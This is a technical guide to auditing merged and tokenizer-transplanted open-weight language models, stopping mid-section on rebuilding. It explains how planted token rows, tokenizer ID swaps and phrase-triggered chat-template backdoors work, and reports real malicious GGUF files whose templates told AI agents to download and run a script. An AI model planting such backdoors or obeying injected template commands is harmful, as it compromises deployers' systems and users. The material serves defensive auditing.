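# Auditing a Merged or Transplanted Open-Weight Language Model Before Deployment

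## How models are assembled from several sources, and what a deployer can compare

An open-weight language model is a trained, text-generating neural network that its developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. Many models on public hubs were made by small teams that took a published model, added pieces of one or more others and uploaded the result, sometimes without any further training. The resulting model can be worse or less safe than every model that went into it, either by accident when the parts are combined or because someone planted a fault in one of them. An audit before deployment looks for both problems, and most of its checks compare the finished model with the models it came from.

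### Tokens, rows and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the list of tokens it can use is its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights form large tables (matrices), which the network applies layer by layer.

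Two of these matrices deal with tokens directly. The input matrix holds one row of numbers per token, and the network looks up that row whenever the token occurs in the text. At the far end, the last layer boils down the text so far into a single vector *h*. The output matrix again holds one row *u* per token, and the score of token *t* as the next piece of text is the product of its row with *h*. A standard formula then turns the scores of all tokens *v* in the vocabulary into probabilities:

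p(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

A token whose output row points the same way as *h* in almost every context will therefore appear in almost every answer. Some models use one matrix for both input and output. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Portuguese model, trained from scratch, that does this. Its 49,152 tokens have rows of 1,536 numbers each, so the shared matrix holds about 75 million weights, a ninth of the network.

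### Ways of composing a model

Every composition has a base model, which supplies most of the final network, and one or more donors, which supply the rest.

In a merge, the donors are usually models that different people have fine-tuned (trained further on narrower material) from the same base. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give the simplest recipe, task arithmetic, in one line:

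W_merged = W_0 + λ Σ_i α_i (W_i − W_0)

Here W_0 stands for the base's weights, W_i for those of donor *i*, α_i for the share given to that donor and λ for the overall strength. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in one donor and 0.47 in another. Adding both donors' differences from the base at full strength gives 0.51, and adding them at half strength gives 0.505. The half-strength result equals the plain average of the two donors because the base drops out of the formula whenever the coefficients sum to one. The sum only makes sense if the weight at a given position plays the same role in every model. This is true of fine-tunes of one base, but networks trained separately generally need an extra step to align them.

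More elaborate merging methods discard small weight differences, or those whose signs conflict across donors, before adding up the rest. These extra steps seem to help little. Hitit and colleagues tested six methods on four base models, using twelve public fine-tunes of each and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1% on average.

An adapter takes up far less space than a full fine-tune. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 needs only 131,072. The deployer can keep the adapter separate and load it at run time, or fold it into the weights permanently. Folding in several adapters at once is a merge like any other. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling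 LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), a study of reusing public adapters, found hundreds of thousands of them on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, each trained for a particular base.

Layer stacking joins the first layers of one model to the later layers of another, without averaging or rescaling any weights. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes such joins between a base model and its chat-tuned version, for both Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, with no retraining. The stacked model's input rows come from the model that supplies the first layers, and its output rows come from the other.

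A tokenizer transplant gives the base model a donor's vocabulary. Tokens found in both vocabularies can keep their existing rows in the base's token matrices. A donor-only token has no row there, so software has to compute one, usually as a weighted mixture of the rows of shared tokens. Corrêa and colleagues did this to three Qwen3 models, replacing a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens with their own Portuguese one of 49,000. Many of the original tokens were useless for Portuguese but still took up memory and slowed the models. The swap removed about 68% of the weights in the token matrices.

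### Who does this, and how often

The main attraction is low cost. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a free toolkit for merging, stacking and transplants, can run a merge on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory, without the donors' training data. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get one that codes in Japanese, and finds this sort of merging most popular in the open-source community. Transplants also have narrower engineering uses, such as giving a small model a large one's vocabulary so that it can draft text for the large one to check.

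Derived models are common, though no count is complete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged or quantized (stored at lower precision to save space). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Their licence comparison drew on 320,065 parent–child pairs, roughly one for every six models. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but they may matter more than their number suggests, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that merged language models often become more popular than their parents.

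All these counts depend on what uploaders declare, and fewer than 30% of the models in the *Atlas* study named a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the hub had grown to 2.9 million repositories by July 2026 and that the field for declaring a parent was still optional and unverified. Among derivatives that do declare a parent, the choice of base has narrowed sharply. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) attributes 69% of new ones in February 2026 to Alibaba's Qwen family. That concentration helps anyone who wants to plant a fault, because a fault designed for one popular base will fit many deployers' models.

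### Three kinds of fault

Merging can reduce a model's abilities even when every component is sound and nobody is at fault. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four adapters that had passed their checks into Llama 3.1 8B at full strength. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval. Accuracy on a harder mathematics test barely changed. At half strength, the GSM8K loss nearly disappeared, but HumanEval accuracy was still almost seven points below the base model's. Hitit and colleagues also added weight differences at full strength, but saw small gains. Their benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and may be less sensitive to this kind of damage than tests in which the model has to write out a working solution.

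Transplants can do more harm. Corrêa and colleagues altered three Qwen3 models. Before any retraining, the largest fell from 68.59 to 58.93 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 77.60 to 35.96 on questions from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. The middle-sized model lost only about six points on ENEM, so larger models did not always lose less. Training on about 50 billion tokens of Portuguese then raised the largest model's overall average above the original's (59.21 against 57.86), but its average on the harder tests stayed about two points below the original's.

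An inherited fault is already present in one donor model and remains after the models are combined. The worrying case is a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger, such as a rare phrase, switches on planted behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker uploads a compromised model and relies on other people's merges to spread the backdoor.

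Carelessness can produce a similar result. When Aharon and colleagues merged unchecked adapters, the model lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 9.2 in the matching run with checked adapters. One adapter caused nearly all of the difference. Its maker had trained it on Llama 3, but the hub offered it for Llama 3.1. The adapter may have worked well on Llama 3, so the fault was strictly in the mismatch, but to an auditor it still looks like an inherited fault because the problem appears when that adapter alone is added and disappears when it is removed. Only six of 80 adapters that the researchers drew at random from public hubs passed their checks.

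The hardest faults to foresee are new behaviours that appear only once the parts are joined, unlike accidental damage from joining, which takes abilities away. Liu and colleagues showed that such a behaviour can be created on purpose by adding a single token to a donor's vocabulary. They measured the token's emission rate, the share of generated answers in which it appears at least once. With Ministral 3B as donor and Qwen2 0.5B as base, the donor never produced the token on GSM8K questions, but after the transplant the base produced it in every answer. In ten of 20 pairings of small models, the base reached an emission rate of at least 50% on one or more sets of prompts after the transplant, while the donor stayed at or below 5%. A deployer who had thoroughly tested both the donor and the base beforehand would have found nothing wrong with either.

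### What there is to compare

Someone who receives a finished model from a stranger has little to compare it with. The post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* states that a checker can usually assume at most that the model came from some specific base, and sometimes not even that. If the maker of a composed model names its base and donors, the deployer can run the same tests on those models too.

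With a reference model, a deployer can measure whether a model's output has become stranger, instead of having to judge whether it is strange on its own. The comparison also reveals changes too small to notice in ordinary use. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a fine-tuned model and its reference assign to every possible next token, and finds traces of the fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for such traces in the weights, so the checker doesn't have to guess which inputs would trigger the behaviour.

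A deployer can also make a third reference, called the clean rebuild, by running the stated recipe on files from the original publishers to produce a private copy of the composed model.

| Composed model against | What a difference can reveal | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| The base | Lost abilities, weakened refusals, tokens that the model suddenly favours | Faults the base already had; which donor is to blame |
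| Each donor | Whether an unwanted behaviour came from that donor, and whether the wanted skill survived | Faults that stay silent until the parts are joined |
| A clean rebuild | A part or setting missing from the stated recipe; changes made to the weights afterwards | Any fault in the published parts or in the recipe, since the rebuild repeats it |

The comparisons are most informative when used together. For example, a composed model might keep inserting the same odd product name into its answers. If the base model also does this, the composition did not cause it. If only one donor does it, the composed model probably inherited the fault from that donor. If neither the base nor any donor does it but the clean rebuild does, combining the models caused it, and downloading the files again will not help. If the rebuild does not do it either, the uploaded model is not what its maker described.

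Rebuilding the merged model from its recipe and getting a match shows only that the maker followed the recipe honestly. If a donor model was poisoned, the poisoning carries over into the merged model, and the rebuild will still match.

### What the deployer has, and what is missing

The checks require the weights and tokenizer files of the composed model and its parts, and enough computing power to run each model separately. This is a modest requirement for most deployers. A model with seven billion weights is about a 15 GB download, and Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion weights account for roughly three quarters of downloads of the open models they track. Generating thousands of test answers from each reference takes longer than the merge did, but it needs no hardware beyond what serving the model requires.

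Publishers release weights far more readily than training data, so a deployer usually cannot search a donor's data for poisoned examples. Documentation also gets shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page was on average about twice as long as its child's.

The deployer also doesn't know what trigger to look for, or whether there is one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a range of detection techniques on a benchmark built around what a defender can realistically do. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

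## How a transplanted token gets its weights, and how that can go wrong

A tokenizer transplant leaves the base model with thousands of tokens for which it has no row. For example, Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, already has about 71,000 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so moving that vocabulary into it means computing rows for the other 57,000. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, showed how to compute the missing rows without training, and added their method to mergekit-tokensurgeon, mergekit's transplant tool. Corrêa and colleagues used the same tool and method for their Portuguese models.

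### Computing a missing row

The tool first finds the shared tokens and leaves their rows unchanged. For a donor-only token *t*, it computes how *t* relates to the shared tokens in the donor, then recreates that relation in the base.

Write d_t for the token's row in the donor, d_j for the donor's row for a shared token *j*, and b_j for the base's row for that same shared token. The tool looks for a small set of shared tokens, with a coefficient α_j for each, whose weighted sum comes close to the donor's row:

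d_t ≈ Σ_j α_j d_j

It then applies the same coefficients to the base's rows, and the result becomes the new token's row:

b_t = Σ_j α_j b_j

Only the coefficients pass from the donor to the base, so the two models' rows can have different lengths, such as 2,000 numbers in the donor and 4,000 in the base.

Trying every possible set of 64 tokens out of 71,000 would take forever. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a standard technique from signal processing, picks them one at a time instead:

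1. Start with a remainder *r* equal to d_t.
2. Multiply *r* with the donor row of every shared token, and add the token with the largest result, ignoring the sign, to the set.
3. Recompute the coefficients of all the tokens chosen so far, so that their weighted sum lies as close as possible to d_t (a least-squares fit).
4. Set *r* to the part that the sum still misses, d_t − Σ_j α_j d_j, and go back to step 2 until the set holds *k* tokens.

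The name comes from step 3. After each fit, the remainder is orthogonal (at right angles) to every row already in the set, so the method never picks the same token twice. It is greedy, meaning it takes the best next token each time and never reconsiders earlier picks, so it may miss a better set. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend a *k* of 64. With *k* at 32, computing about 41,000 rows for a one-billion-weight Llama model took 74 seconds on a single high-end graphics card.

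The tokens that OMP picks are often clearly related to the missing one. The same paper gives ten examples from the vocabulary of Qwen 2.5, with *k* set to eight. Portuguese *várias* ("several") is built mainly from *varias*, *varios* and *diversas*, with a little of the English *various*. The Chinese word for "reader" is built from *readers*, *reader* and the Chinese words for "author" and "student", but also from *retail* and *visually*, which have no obvious connection to it. No coefficient in the ten examples is larger than 0.25, and nearly all are positive.

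### Why the borrowed coefficients usually fit

Reusing the coefficients makes sense if both models arrange their shared tokens in roughly the same way. Suppose that a rotation U, which turns the donor's rows without stretching them, brings each shared token close to its counterpart in the base. Rotating a weighted sum gives the same result as rotating its parts and then adding them up, so

U d_t ≈ Σ_j α_j U d_j ≈ Σ_j α_j b_j = b_t

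and the new row ends up about where the base would have put the token if it had learned it.

There is some evidence that models resemble each other in this way. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that the token rows of different language models often have similar orientations relative to one another. The similarity carried over into the models' inner layers, and they could adapt a steering vector (a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal state) from one model to work in another with rows of a different size. However, they did not find this similarity in every case, and Goddard and Fernandes Neto present the rotation argument as a conceptual justification that they do not try to prove.

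The argument also gives a rough idea of how far wrong a new row can be. If the rotated row of shared token *j* misses its counterpart in the base by a distance m_j, the new row misses its proper place by at most

Σ_j |α_j| m_j

plus the length of whatever remainder OMP left in the donor. In the printed examples the sizes of the coefficients add up to about one. The mismatch between the models then contributes no more error to the new row than a typical shared token already has. That is tolerable for a row of normal length. It's a different matter when large coefficients of opposite sign nearly cancel in the donor, because the row they produce may be shorter than the error.

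### How a faint token becomes a strong one

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose two shared tokens have nearly parallel rows in the donor, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.98, 0.2), but perpendicular rows in the base, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The donor also has a third token, missing from the base, with the row (0.02, −0.2). This row equals A − B in the donor, and its length is only about 0.2.

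OMP first takes the dot product of the third token's row with A, which gives 0.02, and with B, which gives −0.0204. It picks B because that product is slightly larger in magnitude, but B's coefficient of about −0.02 leaves almost the whole row unexplained. In the next round it adds A and refits, and the coefficients jump to 1 for A and −1 for B. The remainder is now zero, so the reconstruction is perfect in the donor. In the base, however, A − B is (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41, about seven times the length of the token's row in the donor.

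| | A | B | A − B | Length of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.2) | (0.02, −0.2) | 0.20 |
| Base | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 |

The length of a difference depends on how much the two rows have in common:

|A − B|² = |A|² + |B|² − 2 A·B

Nearly everything cancels in the donor, where A·B is 0.98, but nothing cancels in the base, where A·B is zero. A true rotation would have preserved A·B, so the error comes from assuming that the two models are alike. OMP cannot detect this error because it computes the coefficients without using the base.

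The length of a token's output row limits its score, which is the dot product of that row with *h* and can't exceed the product of their lengths. If *h* has length 10 in both models, the third token can score at most 2 in the donor but up to 14 in the base. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so those 12 points can make the token's odds more than 100,000 times higher relative to a token whose score is unchanged. The score also depends on direction. A long row that points away from *h* still gives a low score, and the donor may rarely output a token with a row of ordinary length if the donor's *h* seldom points in that row's direction.

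Real rows have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and OMP can combine 64 tokens instead of two. Many small differences between the models can then add up to a large one, even if no pair of tokens is as badly matched as A and B.

### Tokens planted on purpose

*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026), later renamed *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, showed that someone can exploit this gap deliberately. The earlier example of Ministral 3B and Qwen2 0.5B comes from the paper's main experiment, in which five small models each served as donor and as recipient for the other four.

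For each of the 20 pairs, Liu and colleagues added a single token to the donor, ran the transplant and had both models answer 256 prompts from each of three sets: general instructions, reading-comprehension questions and GSM8K problems. They took each model's highest emission rate over the three sets. With 256 prompts per set, the margin of error for each set's rate is about six percentage points at most. Ten pairs succeeded with the recipient's threshold set at 0.5, and 13 succeed if it is lowered to 0.2.

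Success varied widely between pairs. Ministral worked as a donor for all four of the other models, but the planted token almost never appeared in transplants between Qwen2 0.5B and Qwen3 0.6B, whichever was the donor. Transplants between closely related models can still be unsafe. In a later test, Llama 3.2 3B emitted a token transplanted from Llama 3.1 8B at a rate of 1.0, while the donor never produced it.

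Further experiments brought the total to 65 pairs and covered larger models:

| Pairs | Number | Emission rate in the recipient | Emission rate in the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of up to 3 billion weights, with each other | 20 | 0.53 on average | 0.01 on average |
| Three models of 7 to 9 billion, with each other | 6 | 0.54 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Small recipient, large donor | 23 | 0.93 (median) | 0.01 or less in at least 12 pairs |
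| Large recipient, small donor | 16 | 0.65 on average | 0.08 on average (median 0.01) |

In the last row, the average donor rate is well above the median, so a few of those small donors must have produced the token often enough for an ordinary test to catch it.

Many of the transplants behind the headline result of ten pairs out of 20 would have been useless anyway. In nine of the ten, an honest transplant with nothing planted had already raised the recipient's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by more than half. In Qwen3 0.6B with Gemma 2's vocabulary, it rose from 26 to nearly 600. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for pairs in which the honest transplant did little harm, and found six where the planted token still reached an emission rate of at least 0.85 while the donor's rate was below 0.05. Only one of the six comes from the original 20. These six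 pairs are better evidence of a danger to deployers than the larger count, because they show that the effect does not depend on the transplant already being broken.

What users would see depends on the pair and on the text the attacker assigned to the token. The tokenizer's files, not the row's weights, determine this text. In one pair, the recipient ended up repeating the token endlessly. In another, where Ministral received a token from Gemma 2 9B, the token appeared in about 97% of answers but made up less than a quarter of the text, which stayed readable. The demonstrations include an insult in the middle of a mathematics solution and a short tag at the end of a good answer. Such a tag would let an attacker recognise products that use the altered vocabulary.

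### One donor, many recipients

Not knowing which base a deployer will choose is only a small obstacle for an attacker. Liu and colleagues used one Gemma 2 2B model as the donor for 13 different bases from five model families. They changed only the donor's added row, which was different for each base. In eight of the 13 bases, the average emission rate over the three prompt sets was above 0.99, and in ten it was above 0.68. The donor's rate was never higher than 0.03.

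One donor can carry several such rows, because the tool computes each donor-only row from the shared tokens alone and an extra row has no effect on the others. When the researchers put five rows into a single donor, each meant for a different base, all five bases emitted at least one of the planted tokens at a rate of 1.0 on at least one set of prompts. Four of the five responded strongly to the token meant for them. The donor itself produced none of the planted tokens.

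A deployer may be affected without being a target. A row made for Gemma 2 2B also worked in Ministral, at a rate of 0.76, and another made for the same base reached 0.30 in Gemma 3 1B. A warning about a donor is therefore worth taking seriously even if the report concerned a different base.

### Could it happen by chance?

A transplant produces tens of thousands of new rows, which raises the question of whether one could accidentally become a magnet token, one that the model produces far too often. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of undesigned row on two of their pairs, a random row of typical length for the donor and a random row several times as long. Neither ever appeared in the recipient's answers, whereas the designed rows reached 0.64 and 1.0 on the same pairs. In one pair, the oversized row made the donor produce the token in almost every answer, which any test of the donor would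 have revealed.

So a row that has no noticeable effect in the donor but a dominant one in the recipient probably did not arise by accident. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only two pairs and from random rows, which differ somewhat from the rows a real donor has learned for rare words or fragments of code. An auditor who finds such a token has good reason to suspect the donor but no proof of intent.

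Other kinds of bad row do arise by accident, and number tokens are a well-understood case. Llama 3 has 1,110 of them, for groups of up to three digits, while Mistral NeMo has only the ten single digits. Moving Llama's vocabulary into NeMo therefore means inventing about 1,100 rows, and "123" is not a blend of "1", "2" and "3" the way *várias* is a blend of its neighbours. Arithmetic suffers badly. Goddard and Fernandes Neto noticed that when the two vocabularies split numbers differently, the transplanted models often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed several digits.

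A single token can also do damage when the model reads text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a project that added tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. One new token, which stood for a space followed by a line break, had a faulty computed row. That combination is so common that the token appeared in the encoding of many English texts, although nobody had meant to change how the model handled English. The developers removed the tokenizer's rule for building the token, but the tokenizer still found it by looking it up directly in the vocabulary. They then made the entry unreachable and reused its place for another purpose. They advise checking common text in every language the model is meant to keep, because reading the tokenizer's rules would not have exposed the fault.

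The two problems need different tests because a bad output row shows up in what the model writes, while the only sign of a bad input row may be poorer answers to texts that contain the token.

### Would another method be safer?

OMP allows negative coefficients, and the two-dimensional example depends on one. Some older transplant methods use only positive coefficients that add up to 1, so the new row is a weighted average of existing rows and can't be longer than the longest of them. The problem can still occur if two shared tokens point in nearly opposite directions in the donor but in similar directions in the base, because their average is then short in the donor and long in the base.

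Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on three older methods, FOCUS, CLP and WECHSEL, with a few pairs of small models each. In the strongest case for each method, the average emission rate over the three prompt sets was 0.79 for FOCUS, 0.94 for CLP and 0.71 for WECHSEL, and the donors never produced the token. WECHSEL gave the weakest results overall. A deployer therefore gains little by redoing a suspicious transplant with one of these methods if the donor stays the same.

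A better way out is to stop using the donor's rows. The original tokenizer can already spell any new token as a sequence of old ones, so the new row can be the average of the base's own rows for those pieces:

b_t = (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N) / N

*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this to enlarge a vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 125,000, and the Indian-language project used the same formula. The new row depends only on the token's spelling and the base model's existing weights. An outsider who supplies a vocabulary can still choose strange tokens, but has no donor row in which to hide a harmful combination of coefficients. The formula doesn't prevent accidents, as the faulty space-and-line-break token shows.

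Averaging requires more work afterwards, since both projects treat the averages as a starting point for further training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* also builds its enlarged vocabulary so that every new token breaks down neatly into old ones. A donor's vocabulary is made independently, so its tokens may not. It is hard to judge how well these averages would do without training, compared with OMP, because Goddard and Fernandes Neto tested OMP against zeros and against the average of the base's entire vocabulary, but not against the average of a token's own pieces.

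If the deployer can train the model further, the choice of method for setting a token's initial weights may matter less than it seems. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), which compares these methods, cites earlier work in which their ranking changed after even a short period of training. Goddard and Fernandes Neto saw something similar when they moved Qwen's vocabulary into a small Llama model. The model initialized with OMP at first predicted Wikipedia text much better than the one initialized with FOCUS, but after training on two billion tokens, the two performed almost equally well.

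According to Arcee AI's documentation, mergekit by default gives a merged model the combined vocabulary of all its parts. If only one of the models has a token, mergekit copies that model's row unchanged for the others, with no coefficients involved. When the models are fine-tunes of one base, their rows still have much the same meaning, so the token should behave roughly as it did in the donor, and testing the donor is more informative than it is after an OMP transplant. The recipe should show which of the two methods the maker used.

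### How far the evidence reaches

The largest model in the experiments had 14 billion weights, and nearly all the recipients had nine billion or fewer. Most downloaded open models are no bigger than that, but nobody seems to have shown whether the attack works equally well on models ten times the size. The geometry does not depend on a model being small, but success differed widely between pairs of similar size, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric measures do not fully explain the emission rate in a particular pair.

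All the transplants in the study were also training-free. The study did not test what happens if the deployer retrains the token rows on a large amount of text, as Corrêa and colleagues did with 50 billion tokens after their transplant. Each time the model produces the planted token where the training text has a different one, the update lowers that token's score, so such training might well weaken a planted row, but nobody has measured this yet.

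No independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Mergekit's description of its transplant tool mentions no safeguard against such rows. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the new rows in the recipient during the transplant and recording the source of each vocabulary change, but they have not fully evaluated either measure. Existing scanners for odd-looking rows largely missed the planted tokens, so the most direct way to look for them is to check the composed model's output.

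## Checking the files and rebuilding the model from its recipe

A deployer can find several kinds of fault without generating any text. Reading and comparing files takes minutes and can expose attacks that a benchmark would miss because they activate only on a particular phrase. Rebuilding the model from its stated recipe takes longer and shows whether the recipe is accurate.

### Listing the parts

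The auditor first lists every component: the base model, each donor and adapter, any tokenizer from elsewhere, and the merging software. Each entry needs a publisher, an exact version and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. On Hugging Face, the exact version is the commit, an identifier for one saved state of a repository. The repository's name is not enough because it leads to whatever the owner uploaded last.

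In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain. The list includes each model's name, version, producer, hash and lineage (the models it descends from). For a composed model, the deployer should also hash the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, since these are much easier to alter than the weights. Makers of merged models rarely supply an inventory this complete, and many don't name even one parent model, so the deployer will usually have to compile it.

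KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, used a hash to identify a harmful model without downloading it. KIberblick requested only the file list from Ollama, a service for running models locally, and found in it the hash of a file that Hugging Face had already disabled. A matching hash proves only that two files are the same, not that they are safe.

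A digital signature adds proof of who published the files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the publisher's public certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub.

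IBM has whoever checks a signature name the expected signer. This matters because a stranger can put a valid signature on a harmful file. The signatures on the donor models don't cover the new files that merging creates, but they can confirm that the donors used in a clean rebuild are genuine.

### Weight files

Older PyTorch weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run commands on the deployer's computer when the file loads. The safetensors format can't do this because it holds only numbers and a table describing them. A deployer should insist on safetensors for the composed model and all its parts, and reject any model that loads only with the uploader's own Python code.

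GGUF, a single-file format popular for quantized models, needs one more check. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that common programs read only the parts of a GGUF file listed in its header and ignore anything after the weights. An attacker can therefore append a whole program without changing how the model behaves. The safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes. For GGUF, the deployer can calculate where the file should end and compare that with its actual length:

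expected end = start of the weight data + end of the farthest matrix within it

The hub's virus scan is no substitute for checking the files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face scans only files smaller than 2 GB, which excludes most weight files of models with several billion weights. Düzgün also found that one attacker had compressed the hidden program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise.

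### Configuration and tokenizer

The configuration file gives the number and size of the layers, the size of the vocabulary and the tokens that end an answer. Any difference from the base model's configuration should follow from the recipe. For example, a stacked model may have more layers, and a transplanted one will usually have a different vocabulary size, but there is no obvious reason for a plain merge to change either.

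The tokenizer needs a closer look. Its vocabulary assigns each token a number, which determines the row the model looks up. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes what happens if someone changes one of these numbers. In the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If "deny" is also given 3499, the model processes "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users", even though its weights have not changed and the user still sees the original words. A similar edit can corrupt the output, so that the model correctly outputs the number for "deny" but the tokenizer converts it to "allow". Widely used loading software does not check that each number belongs to only one token.

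A short script can find this edit, because two tokens now share 3499 and none has 9772. But if the attacker had swapped the two numbers, there would be no duplicate or gap, and text converted to numbers and back would come out unchanged. Only an entry-by-entry comparison with a trusted tokenizer would reveal the swap.

The right tokenizer to compare against depends on how the model was made. If a merge keeps the base's vocabulary, every token should have the same number as in the base. After a transplant, the numbers should normally match the donor's. A merge that combines several vocabularies may renumber tokens, so the deployer has to match them by text and check that each one still has the right row. The comparison should also cover the special tokens, the rules for splitting text and any rule that replaces characters before the lookup.

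File comparisons can miss planted tokens. Liu and colleagues added theirs as new vocabulary entries, which anyone can see, but they point out that an attacker could instead take over one of the reserved, unused entries that many vocabularies contain. The vocabulary would stay the same size and no extra file would appear. If the donor is a copy of a well-known model, comparing it with the original may still reveal a renamed entry or a changed row. Without a trusted original, the deployer has to rely on tests of the token rows, such as scans for under-trained tokens, and on the model's output.

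NVIDIA's example also requires someone to have write access to the tokenizer file, so the file can be altered on the deployer's own server after a clean download. The company recommends checking the file at run time too, and logging token IDs as well as text.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers for who is speaking. It runs before every answer and can add instructions that the user never sees. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the templates of 18 models from seven families. When a trigger phrase appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. They measured no loss without the phrase, so an ordinary benchmark would not have detected the backdoor.

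Reading the template catches this fault far more effectively than testing does. The added code took fewer than ten lines, which are easy to overlook in a template of several hundred but stand out in a line-by-line comparison with the publisher's original. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one, so the deployer should extract the template from the downloaded file. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, while other models usually have it in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja.

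A merged model's recipe narrows down what its chat template should be. Arcee AI's documentation lists three options for mergekit: the most common template among the input models, one of five built-in templates, or text written into the recipe. If the model's template fits none of these, someone changed it after the merge or left something out of the recipe.

Differences can be innocent. Fogel and colleagues note that organisations often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules. They consider a plain comparison impractical for a hub, which would have to review every such edit, but a deployer with one model has only one set of changes to read. The deployer can look for a condition that searches the user's message for a specific phrase and then adds an instruction. An attacker can encode the phrase to disguise it, which may fool an automatic scanner, but the extra lines will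 still show up in the comparison.

Running templates in a restricted environment does not solve the problem, because it protects the computer only from templates that try to run code. These templates just add text, as any template does. The simplest defence is to replace the supplied template with the base publisher's, provided the composed model expects the same conversation format.

### How common such attacks are

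Attackers have used both hidden programs and altered templates outside the laboratory. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two of the models had a password-stealing Windows program stored after the weights, and a template that made the model begin each answer with a command to unpack and start the program. In the other three, the words "What is" triggered a template instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Loading the models was harmless by itself because a user or an agent still had to run the command.

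The first account uploaded its two models with clean templates and replaced the templates days later. A deployer who had approved the early version and stayed on that commit would not have received the altered template, but would still have received the hidden program, which was in the file from the start.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but most of those repositories do not contain GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 do, which makes the rate about one in 45,000. An anonymous, undated scan called *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or one in 7,700. The two scans may have defined "malicious" differently, since *Canary* also looks for templates that only suppress content or alter what the model says.

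Neither rate measures how often the weights are at fault. The Malspark scan checked for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it could have missed a planted token row, a backdoor learned in training or a badly damaged merge. It also covered the hub on only one day, and a template scan one day earlier would have missed two of the five models. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one person may download a model several times and many people presumably never ran the command.

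### Rebuilding the model

The clean rebuild tests whether the stated recipe really produces the uploaded weights. With mergekit, the recipe is a short text file that gives the merging method, the input models and their shares, the number format, and the choice of tokenizer and chat template. The procedure has four steps:

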